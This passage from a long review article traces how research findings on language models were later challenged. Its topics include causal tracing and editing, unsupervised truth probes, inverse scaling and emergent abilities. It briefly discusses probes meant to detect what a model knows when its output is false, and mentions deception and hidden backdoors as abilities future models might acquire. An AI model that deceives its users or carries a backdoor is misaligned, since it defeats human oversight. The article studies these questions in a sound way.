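
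Davidson and colleagues found weaker signs of this in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using the weekly American music charts. The models were better at rejecting a wrong song for a given position when it was a random song from the top ten than when it had held that position the week before or after. This could be ordinary confusion between neighbouring weeks, so it is not clear evidence that these models accept superseded facts.

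### What year the model takes it to be

The answer to a question about the "current" view depends on the date, and models do not represent the current year consistently. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured the year models assume by asking them directly and by inferring it from grammar. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was". The researchers tried successive years until the present and future forms ("is", "are", "will") became more likely than the past ones, and took that as the year the model's grammar implied.

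Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. Estimates from Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method were off by 2.71 years. Cheng and colleagues designed their method to find the effective cutoff for a particular source, which can be much earlier than the end of the training data, so the larger difference doesn't make the method wrong.

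The stated year has a different origin. Before fine-tuning, a small OLMo 2 model gave very different years depending on the wording of the question. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it consistently gave 2023, the most common year in those conversations. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning data, the model gave 2223. This may help to explain why GPT-OSS-120B reports an odd cutoff of September 2021. That was also the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, so the newer model could have picked up the date from text that older chatbots wrote.

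Telling a model the date changes the year it states much more easily than the year its grammar implies. The researchers fine-tuned the small OLMo 2 model to expect the current year in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. When given 351 different years, it stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its grammar matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Results for larger models varied. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the right year, and its grammar matched 53% of the time.

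A chatbot that correctly says it is December 2026 may therefore still process some sentences as though it were a year or two earlier. It is unknown whether this makes its account of a research finding more outdated, because van Adrichem and colleagues did not test that. They tried to infer the current year from models' factual knowledge but got no clear result, as one would expect if knowledge of different subjects stops at different dates.

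### Telling the causes apart

The remedy depends on the cause. If the model never learned of the revision, it needs newer text, usually from a search. If it learned both versions, a better question may be enough to get the newer one.

A first step is to compare the answer with what was accepted at the model's cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues sort wrong answers about office-holders this way. They used a cutoff of September 2022 for Llama 2 7B, which named Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was still governor at the cutoff, so that answer was out of date. The model also named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left before the cutoff, so the cutoff cannot fully explain that error.

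The next step is to ask about other developments in the subject. The signs below follow from how each cause works, but only the last has been used in an experiment, and nobody appears to have tried them together on research findings.

| Cause | Sign in the answers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The revision came after the cutoff | The answer was right at the cutoff, and no rewording brings out the revision | Office-holders and news; necessarily true of research findings too |
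| The effective cutoff is early | The model lacks most developments in the subject from the months or years before its stated cutoff | Wikipedia pages and news |
| The correction is rare in the training text | The model describes other work from the same period but not the correction | Simple facts; medical findings show a similar pattern, but the cause is unproven |
| The model has learned both versions | A plain question gets the old version and a dated question gets the new one | Office-holders only |

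The second and third causes are hard to separate, because an early effective cutoff partly results from old text outnumbering new text. But an early cutoff is a reason to distrust the model on the whole subject after a certain date, while a poorly publicised correction is a reason to distrust it only on that correction.

The sign for the fourth cause may also be less reliable for research findings. The models in TempoMed-Bench handled dates badly, although those questions were about past years rather than the present. A question that hints at a revision can also lead a model to invent one, so giving the new version shows that the model knows it only if the details are right.

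An office also has one holder at a time, so Hossain and colleagues can compare two names. But the later version of a revised finding is often the earlier version with a condition added, and a model that has learned both could blend them into an answer that matches neither.

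## Establishing where a finding now stands

To judge whether a model's account of a finding is out of date, a reader has to know the current account. Another language model could also be out of date, so the reader has to start from the sources. The five steps below produce a short record of one finding, marked with the date.

1. Write down the original claim, with the models, the tasks and the date. Take it from the paper itself, because summaries often leave out the authors' hedges.
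2. Find the work that challenged it. Recent papers on the same subject are a good place to start, since their authors usually describe both the claim and the criticism.
3. State exactly which inference the critics challenged. The measurements, their interpretation and their extension to other models can each fail separately.
4. Look for the original authors' reply and for later tests, preferably by people who wrote neither paper.
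5. Record what survives, what does not and what researchers still dispute. Give the date of the search and the date of the newest evidence.

The third step is easy to skip, and skipping it leads to over-correction. When a paper is described as refuted, later work may have refuted only one sentence in its discussion and none of the numbers in its results.

### Why corrections are hard to find

Machine learning mostly lacks an official process for correcting conference papers, so in 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Critiques would go through peer review, the criticised authors could respond, and the conference would link each critique to the original paper.

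Their examples show where critiques end up without such a track. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He thought the field would not value a paper about this, so he described it only on Twitter. In another case, the online journal *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. The critique has 2% as many citations as the paper.

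One objection to the proposed track is that conferences already accept some critiques, and one that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning won an award. Another is that a special track might attract nit-picking. Refutations can also be wrong. The critics of one defence against adversarial examples first reported that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge relying partly on anecdote. But their description of the problem could be right even if a new track is the wrong solution.

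In AI safety, failed replications often surface only in forum posts. Sometimes a researcher reports that a well-received paper is mostly false, or that its result appears only under one evaluation set-up, but doesn't name the paper. Such a post is a reason for more caution in general, but nobody can use it to correct the record of a particular finding. Other papers replicate in part, and whether that matters depends on what they originally claimed, which is another reason to begin with the original wording.

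### Weighing the sources

Where a paper was published matters less than what the researchers did. Peer review shows that a few experts read the paper and found it acceptable. They usually have only weeks and seldom rerun the experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a paper that won an award at ICML in 2022 for reporting that a way of condensing training data also protects privacy. Critics replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline.

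A preprint has not been through peer review, and its authors can replace it at any time, so the record should list the version it relies on. Ignoring preprints isn't practical, because much of the newest evidence appears in them first.

A post from an AI laboratory may report tests on models that outsiders cannot examine, which makes it valuable but hard to check. It helps to consider what the laboratory would have liked to find. Google DeepMind's researchers had little to gain from reporting that their own sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes, so that result deserves more trust than an announcement of success would.

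A forum replication can be as good as a paper if it names the original, uses the same models and prompts, and includes code. If it does none of these, it is only a lead to follow up.

A critique is more informative if the critics reproduced the original result before changing anything, because the change then probably explains the different outcome. If they did not, they may have run a different experiment. Ten papers that only mention a critique in their introductions show that the field has accepted it, but they do not confirm it, because they add no new tests.

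When experts still disagree about a finding, the first step is to identify the point of disagreement. They often accept the same measurements but differ over how to interpret them or how far the result extends. The record should then state what they agree on as established and the rest as disputed, with each side's reasons. The number of papers on each side is a poor guide to which is right, because one group can write several. If only one group has made a criticism and nobody else has tested it, "challenged, not yet tested" is an accurate entry.

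### Where a network stores a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a model stores facts such as the city the Space Needle is in. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run the model reads the normal prompt and the researchers save its activations. In the second they add random noise to the subject's name, so that the model usually loses the answer. In the third they add the same noise but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the answer comes back:

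indirect effect = P(answer | noise, one activation restored) − P(answer | noise)

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's full internal state at a single point, the last token of the subject's name in the fifteenth layer, recovered 8.7 points. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each token separately. At that same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

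Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. To test this, they built ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. ROME worked well, and they took this as support for the hypothesis.

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this link in the argument in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For 652 facts that GPT-J (six billion parameters) completed correctly, they compared the tracing effect in a layer with the success of a ROME edit in the same layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero in most other layers.

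The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. With other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2%.

So the mistake was to infer that the layer carrying a fact is the layer to edit. The tracing measurements were not in question. Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with helping to reveal the role of the MLPs at the subject's last token, and conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. They also thank Meng and David Bau, another of the original authors, for discussing their conclusions, so the original team knew of the criticism, though they may not have agreed with it.

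A more critical 2024 paper, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, reports that many traces lack the pattern Meng and colleagues described, and that ROME's edits did much worse when the test used a synonym or reversed the fact. A model edited to name Rome as the capital of Canada, for example, may not name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about locating facts in general. They confirmed in three newer models that editing the parts identified by causal tracing was often no better than updating the whole network. But for facts about which sport an athlete plays, they also trained probes on each layer and selected the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, which suggests that the model looks up the sport there.

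After replacing the facts, the researchers retrained each model on half of the original answers and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the traced locations recovered as much as 63% of the answers they had supposedly lost, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered only about 20%. This comparison comes from a single task, because in the others the facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn whichever method the researchers had used.

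Guo and colleagues disagree with Hase and colleagues less than they suggest. Both groups found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Guo and colleagues read the earlier work as arguing that localisation is not useful for editing, and they present their result as a correction. But Hase and colleagues wrote only that better understanding "may not always" help to change a model's behaviour, and they thought interpretability would probably help with editing at least sometimes.

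Work from 2026 fits this picture. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early-to-middle MLP region in several newer models, including some that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose the editing layers by testing them directly. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris led to layers 16, 12 and 20, a small illustration of why tracing is imprecise. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) cites Hase and colleagues for the view that localisation "is not automatically an editing recipe", which is good evidence of how researchers now describe the matter but does not test it again.

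A recent source can still give an outdated account of a finding. The 2025 survey *Memory in Large Language Models* credits Meng and colleagues with being the first "to prove" that models store facts in locally editable modules, but their abstract mentions only "finding evidence". The survey also gives 8.7% as the effect of the MLPs, but that is the figure for the full internal state, and the MLP figure is 6.6%. A model trained on text from late 2025 could have learned the older version from a newly published source.

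### A probe for what a model knows

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model internally treats as true, even when its output is false, and to do so without labelled answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "No" (x⁻). It then trains a linear probe p on the model's activations to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

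L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features of a model other than truth have this consistency, so a low-loss probe would probably have found the model's representation of truth.

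Burns and colleagues tested the probe on ten datasets in 2022. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. They left a sixth model out of the average because it had trained on most of the datasets. Misleading prompts lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. They called their results an initial step.

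Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attacked the reasoning with a short proof. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, and let h be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it does not. Now define a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss becomes:

L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0 = 0

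This probe reaches zero, the best possible value, but has nothing to do with truth. The proof shows only that such probes exist. They might not be linear, or training might never find them, so the argument also needed experiments.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes separated positive reviews from negative ones when the prompts were unmodified, in line with the 2022 results. Adding the extra words reduced the probes' accuracy to chance, and many of them instead perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

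When a more realistic version of the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. With an instruction-trained model, this happened only when Alice stated her opinion more emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice in the prompt, rather than tracking Alice's opinion.

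The criticism applies to the inference that a consistent, accurate probe reads the model's knowledge, not to the 2022 accuracy figures. Burns had already proposed an answer in December 2022: a model may have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text from the internet should require a model to represent the beliefs of a great many people and groups. Burns commented on drafts of their paper, but whether these features are few remains a matter of judgement.

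Forum posts made some of these points before conference papers did. In March 2023 Fabien Roger described several different probes that all had a low loss and high accuracy, so a low loss could not single out one representation of truth. In May Scott Emmons pointed out that principal component analysis did 97 to 98% as well as the new method in the original paper's own results. This standard technique finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use logical consistency.

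Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help explain what Emmons noticed. They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with nine datasets. Accuracy was 99 or 100% on some simple ones, such as statements about cities, but near chance on two others. On five datasets where the method worked, they then trained probes with only one term of the loss. Accuracy was 60 to 70% with the consistency term alone and 81 to 100% with the confidence term alone.

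So the term meant to capture the logic of truth contributed less than the confidence term, which was meant to prevent a trivial solution. According to Schouten and Bloem, the confidence term steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in well-constructed pairs one of those directions is often truth. They rewrote the method to look for consistency relative to that variation. The new version was about as accurate, and its accuracy no longer depended on the probe's random starting values.

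Other researchers have tried to repair or replace contrast-consistent search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes how the activations are normalised to address the problem of distracting features. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead searches for a set of labels the model finds mutually predictable. This method beat contrast-consistent search by 90.9% to 63.0% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and by 77% to 67% on school mathematics. These scores don't show that it avoids the problem of distracting features, because the benchmarks may not contain a feature more prominent than truth.

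In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on data that do contain such features. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Changes in punctuation or tense did much less harm.

They also tested the methods on judging whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. None of the methods was reliable, including combinations of several methods and a version of cluster normalisation that the team tried on a smaller scale. They did not run the 2025 label-searching method, but they included one that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate.

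By early 2026, the criticism had held up on newer models and other methods. Contrast-consistent search still often finds truth in simple, carefully paired data, so saying it doesn't work would be an over-correction. But a user who lacks the right answers has no dependable way to tell when it has found something else.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks where they don't, with awards of up to $100,000. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organisers asked entrants for a dataset, an argument for why the task mattered and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. Eleven of the more than eighty entries won third prizes, and none won first or second. The organisers tested the winning tasks on models with up to 280 billion parameters.

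Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on four tasks, fell and then recovered in the largest model on six, and improved throughout on one.

One of the tasks, Redefine, illustrates how this could happen. In a typical question, the model must treat "998+109" as text and give the first digit. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1,107 and answers 1. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models guess because they can neither add nor follow the instruction, that medium-sized models answer wrongly because they can add, and that a large enough model can follow the instruction and ignore the sum. They call this explanation speculative and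 did not test it. Redefine was one of the four tasks on which even the largest PaLM model had not recovered.

The measurements still hold, but the extrapolation from them failed, as in the earlier invented example about flattery. It would be wrong to say that inverse scaling was refuted, because four tasks kept their downward trend under the contest's own prompts. Adding one worked example to the prompt made those four curves flat or U-shaped, but that is a different test. A recovery also doesn't mean that a model has mastered the task. On several of the six tasks that recovered, the largest model still scored close to the smallest or below it.

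The critique appeared in November 2022 and the full paper about the contest in June 2023, so someone who sorts the two by date could mistake the original claim for the reply. The critique also changed after publication. Wei and colleagues used modified prompts in the first version and the contest's exact prompts from the second version on, so the first version reports results from a different test. They thank Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, for feedback that went into the second version.

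The split of four, six and one comes from PaLM, a single family of models from 2022, so we can't infer from it how the leading models of 2026 would do on the same tasks.

### The dated records

The three records might look like this in December 2026.

| | Causal tracing | Contrast-consistent search | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | Middle-layer MLPs recall facts, and editing them there works | A probe can find what a model knows without labelled answers | Larger models do worse on eleven tasks |
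| Original models | GPT-2 XL | Six models, including T5 and GPT-J | Several families, up to 280 billion parameters |
| Challenged inference | The traced layer is the best one to edit | A consistent probe has found knowledge | The trend will continue in larger models |
| What survives | Tracing finds a region involved in recall | The probe finds a prominent feature, which is often truth in simple data | The original measurements, and the downward trend on four tasks in PaLM |
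| Still open | Whether other ways of locating facts reliably improve editing | Whether any unsupervised method can single out a model's own knowledge | How current models do on these tasks |
| Newest test in the record | July 2026 | February 2026 | November 2022, later revised |

The last row shows which record to recheck first. If a model gives a different account of inverse scaling, its answer may reflect a test that is missing from the record, so the reader should ask for the source before marking the answer wrong.

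## Whether abilities emerge suddenly with scale

The original claim that abilities emerge suddenly with scale dates from 2022, and the best-known rebuttal dates from 2023. Later work found that the rebuttal explains some of the reported jumps in ability but not all.

### The 2022 claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined emergent abilities as those that only larger models have, and inferred that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. On a graph, scores stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance. Wei and colleagues compared this to a phase transition, an abrupt physical change such as water freezing.

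The paper mainly surveys earlier results. Many of its examples, including the five in the table, use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples and the model gets no further training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train the model.

| Task | Model family | Size at which the score rose | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
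| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On the Word in Context benchmark, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when its prompt contained one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. PaLM later scored above chance without those changes, apparently because it was larger.

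The claim mattered for safety because dangerous abilities might appear in the same way. Wei and colleagues mention deception, hidden backdoors and producing harmful content as behaviours that might exist only in future models. If abilities appear without warning, safety tests on one model give little assurance about the next, larger one.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" was more careful than many summaries of it. It did not treat the size at which an ability appears as fixed, since a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks where two models more than twice its size did not. It also warned that a metric requiring an exact match can make gradual improvement on long answers look like emergence. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, larger models had lower cross-entropy loss, meaning they gave the right answer a higher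 probability, even while their scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues considered the metric an incomplete explanation at best, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed that warning into a rival explanation. (Rylan Schaeffer later led the proposal for a "Refutations and Critiques" track.) They start by supposing that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, for example as a power law:

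loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c > 0 and α < 0

The loss is minus the logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token. So p also changes smoothly, rising towards 1:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long, and that a model scores 1 if every token is correct and 0 otherwise. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the average score is:

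accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens are not independent, so this is only an approximation. They compare it with a metric that gives partial credit, the token edit distance. This is the number of tokens that someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, and it is roughly L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

| Probability of getting each token right (p) | Average number of tokens right | Exact-match accuracy (p⁵) |
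|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.77 |

Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with independent probability p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds one correct token on average, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase raises exact-match accuracy by 14 percentage points and the second by 42. Longer answers make the effect stronger. With twenty tokens, exact-match accuracy would be below 0.1% at p = 0.7 and 12% at p = 0.9.

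Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% over a short period.

A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.3 probability of getting each token right would get a five-token answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test with 100 questions, it would most likely score zero, and researchers might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

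On multiple-choice tests, a model gets the point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1, although the model has hardly changed.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

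They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as p^L implies. This is good evidence that the metric exaggerated the jump in arithmetic. But they tested only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the results cannot show whether progress between those two sizes was smooth.

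The researchers could not query most of the other models, so they used published BIG-Bench results. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the jumps did not appear under most of the other metrics, so the percentage probably doesn't just reflect how many tasks use those two metrics.

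"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the public outputs of LaMDA, a Google model family, replacing the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities. The jumps in performance disappeared under the new metric.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The average error of autoencoders, small networks that compress and reconstruct images, fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability appeared to emerge suddenly. They got a similar result by crediting an image classifier only when it identified every image in a set correctly.

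The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that metrics created every jump in the 2022 survey. Schaeffer and colleagues write in their limitations section that large language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only "some previously claimed emergent abilities" appear to be mirages.

An earlier abstract, quoted in a forum post titled *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, called existing claims of emergence "creations of the researcher's analyses". The published abstract concludes more cautiously that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models".

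The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, according to Schaeffer's page. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI wrote in its coverage that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". A language model that learned about the paper from its abstract and the news coverage could easily have missed the limitations.

### Whether smooth metrics answer the claim

Wei replied in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that users often want an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs the answer 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

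Schaeffer and colleagues use the arithmetic of p^L to explain why the curve is steep. Wei argues that the steep curve can still be the one that matters, which does not conflict with that arithmetic. The same holds for safety. If an attack on a computer system takes twenty correct steps, a model that gets eighteen right may be harmless, while a slightly better model may be dangerous.

Wei also disputed the evidence, noting that even under cross-entropy loss, the curve for one BIG-Bench task, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, bends sharply in a way that would have been hard to predict. In another of his examples, several metrics that give partial credit all rise sharply at the same scale. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, similarly said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the literature still contains jumps even with continuous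 metrics or one-step predictions.

Researchers who find a smooth metric after a jump could not necessarily have used it to predict the jump. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores, but thought that such a result would be very significant. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable in the sense that the 2023 paper does not explain when a metric will improve abruptly.

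Using the formula p^L also requires knowing what a task's steps are. In an addition problem, the steps are the digits. For many reasoning tasks, Windows on Theory points out, researchers may not know how to divide the task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. So they might forecast the next model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

A later study led by Schaeffer, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), examines why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. Researchers can predict fairly well how the probability of the correct answer changes with scale, but the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

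For example, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.3 answers wrongly if the other three options have 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, but correctly if they have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. Forecasting only the correct option's probability therefore isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

The study also found that switching to a continuous metric such as the Brier score was not enough to make performance predictable. This qualifies the claim in the 2023 paper's abstract that linear or continuous metrics produce "smooth, continuous, predictable changes". The 2023 paper's lead author also worked on the later study.

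### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed measuring a model's progress by its pretraining loss instead of its size. Size is a poor guide to ability because a small model trained on plenty of good data can beat a larger one. For example, LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

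"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (Du et al., 2024) reports on more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, all trained with the same data, tokenisation and architecture. The paper tests them on twelve datasets, six in English and six in Chinese. Models with the same pre-training loss performed about equally well, whatever their size and however long they had trained.

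On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

To check whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option, which is continuous. The threshold remained. The Brier score was less clear, because it had been improving even before the loss reached 2.2. For one question, it is:

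Brier score = Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²

Here ŷⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model that guesses evenly among four options gives each a probability of 0.25 and scores (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Du and colleagues found that the models did no better than this before the threshold.

A Brier score can therefore improve without any gain in knowledge. A hypothetical model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to an option chosen at random and 0.1 to each of the other three would have an average score of 1.02. If it learned only to spread its probability evenly, its score would improve to 0.75, but it still could not answer the questions. The same effect might account for part of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores.

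Du and colleagues redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher pretraining loss and present in models with a lower one. To connect this with size, they use a scaling law for a fixed amount of training data:

loss(N) = ℓ + (N₀/N)^a

Here ℓ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and a are positive constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls below a threshold η, then setting loss(N) equal to η gives the size at which it appears:

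N = N₀ × (η − ℓ)^(−1/a)

A threshold in loss thus becomes a threshold in size, as in the 2022 graphs.

This is strong evidence against the view that all thresholds come from discontinuous metrics. It is weaker support for the most dramatic version of the original claim, because scores rose gradually once they were above chance. The continuous metrics also covered only the two exam datasets. The 2.2 threshold depends on the training data and tokeniser, so it does not apply to other models, and researchers find such a threshold only after some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

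### Jumps during training

Other researchers have looked for jumps while a single model trains. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they had copies saved throughout the training of ten models with different random starting values.

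In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The successful models learned at very different points in training, though larger ones learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one saved copy of a model and the next.

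Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely cause. Just before the ability appeared, several attention heads, which move information between tokens, learned useful patterns, such as attending to the previous token. The researchers took these patterns from the first copy that could do the task and imposed them on the copy before it. Patching up to 16 heads this way recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy probably failed because it hadn't yet learned the patterns.

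The models are small, the tasks are simple, and most of the analysis uses one prompt per task. The jumps also happen during training, whereas Wei and colleagues described jumps between model sizes.

Random differences between training runs may connect the two. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models of the same size can fall into two groups, one that learns a task and one that fails. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure instead of an all-or-nothing score. They took the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over the answers. This measure is still not linear, since a single bad token determines an answer's score, so it does not meet every objection in the 2023 paper.

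Suppose 20% of training runs acquire an ability at one model size and 80% do at the next. Someone who trained one model of each size would have a 64% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which would look like a jump from 0% to 100%. Developers rarely train several copies of their largest models, so some published jumps may partly reflect luck.

There is also a theoretical case for real thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result refutes the idea that every threshold must come from the metric, but it concerns a purpose-built task and doesn't show which of the abilities in the 2022 survey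 have such a threshold.

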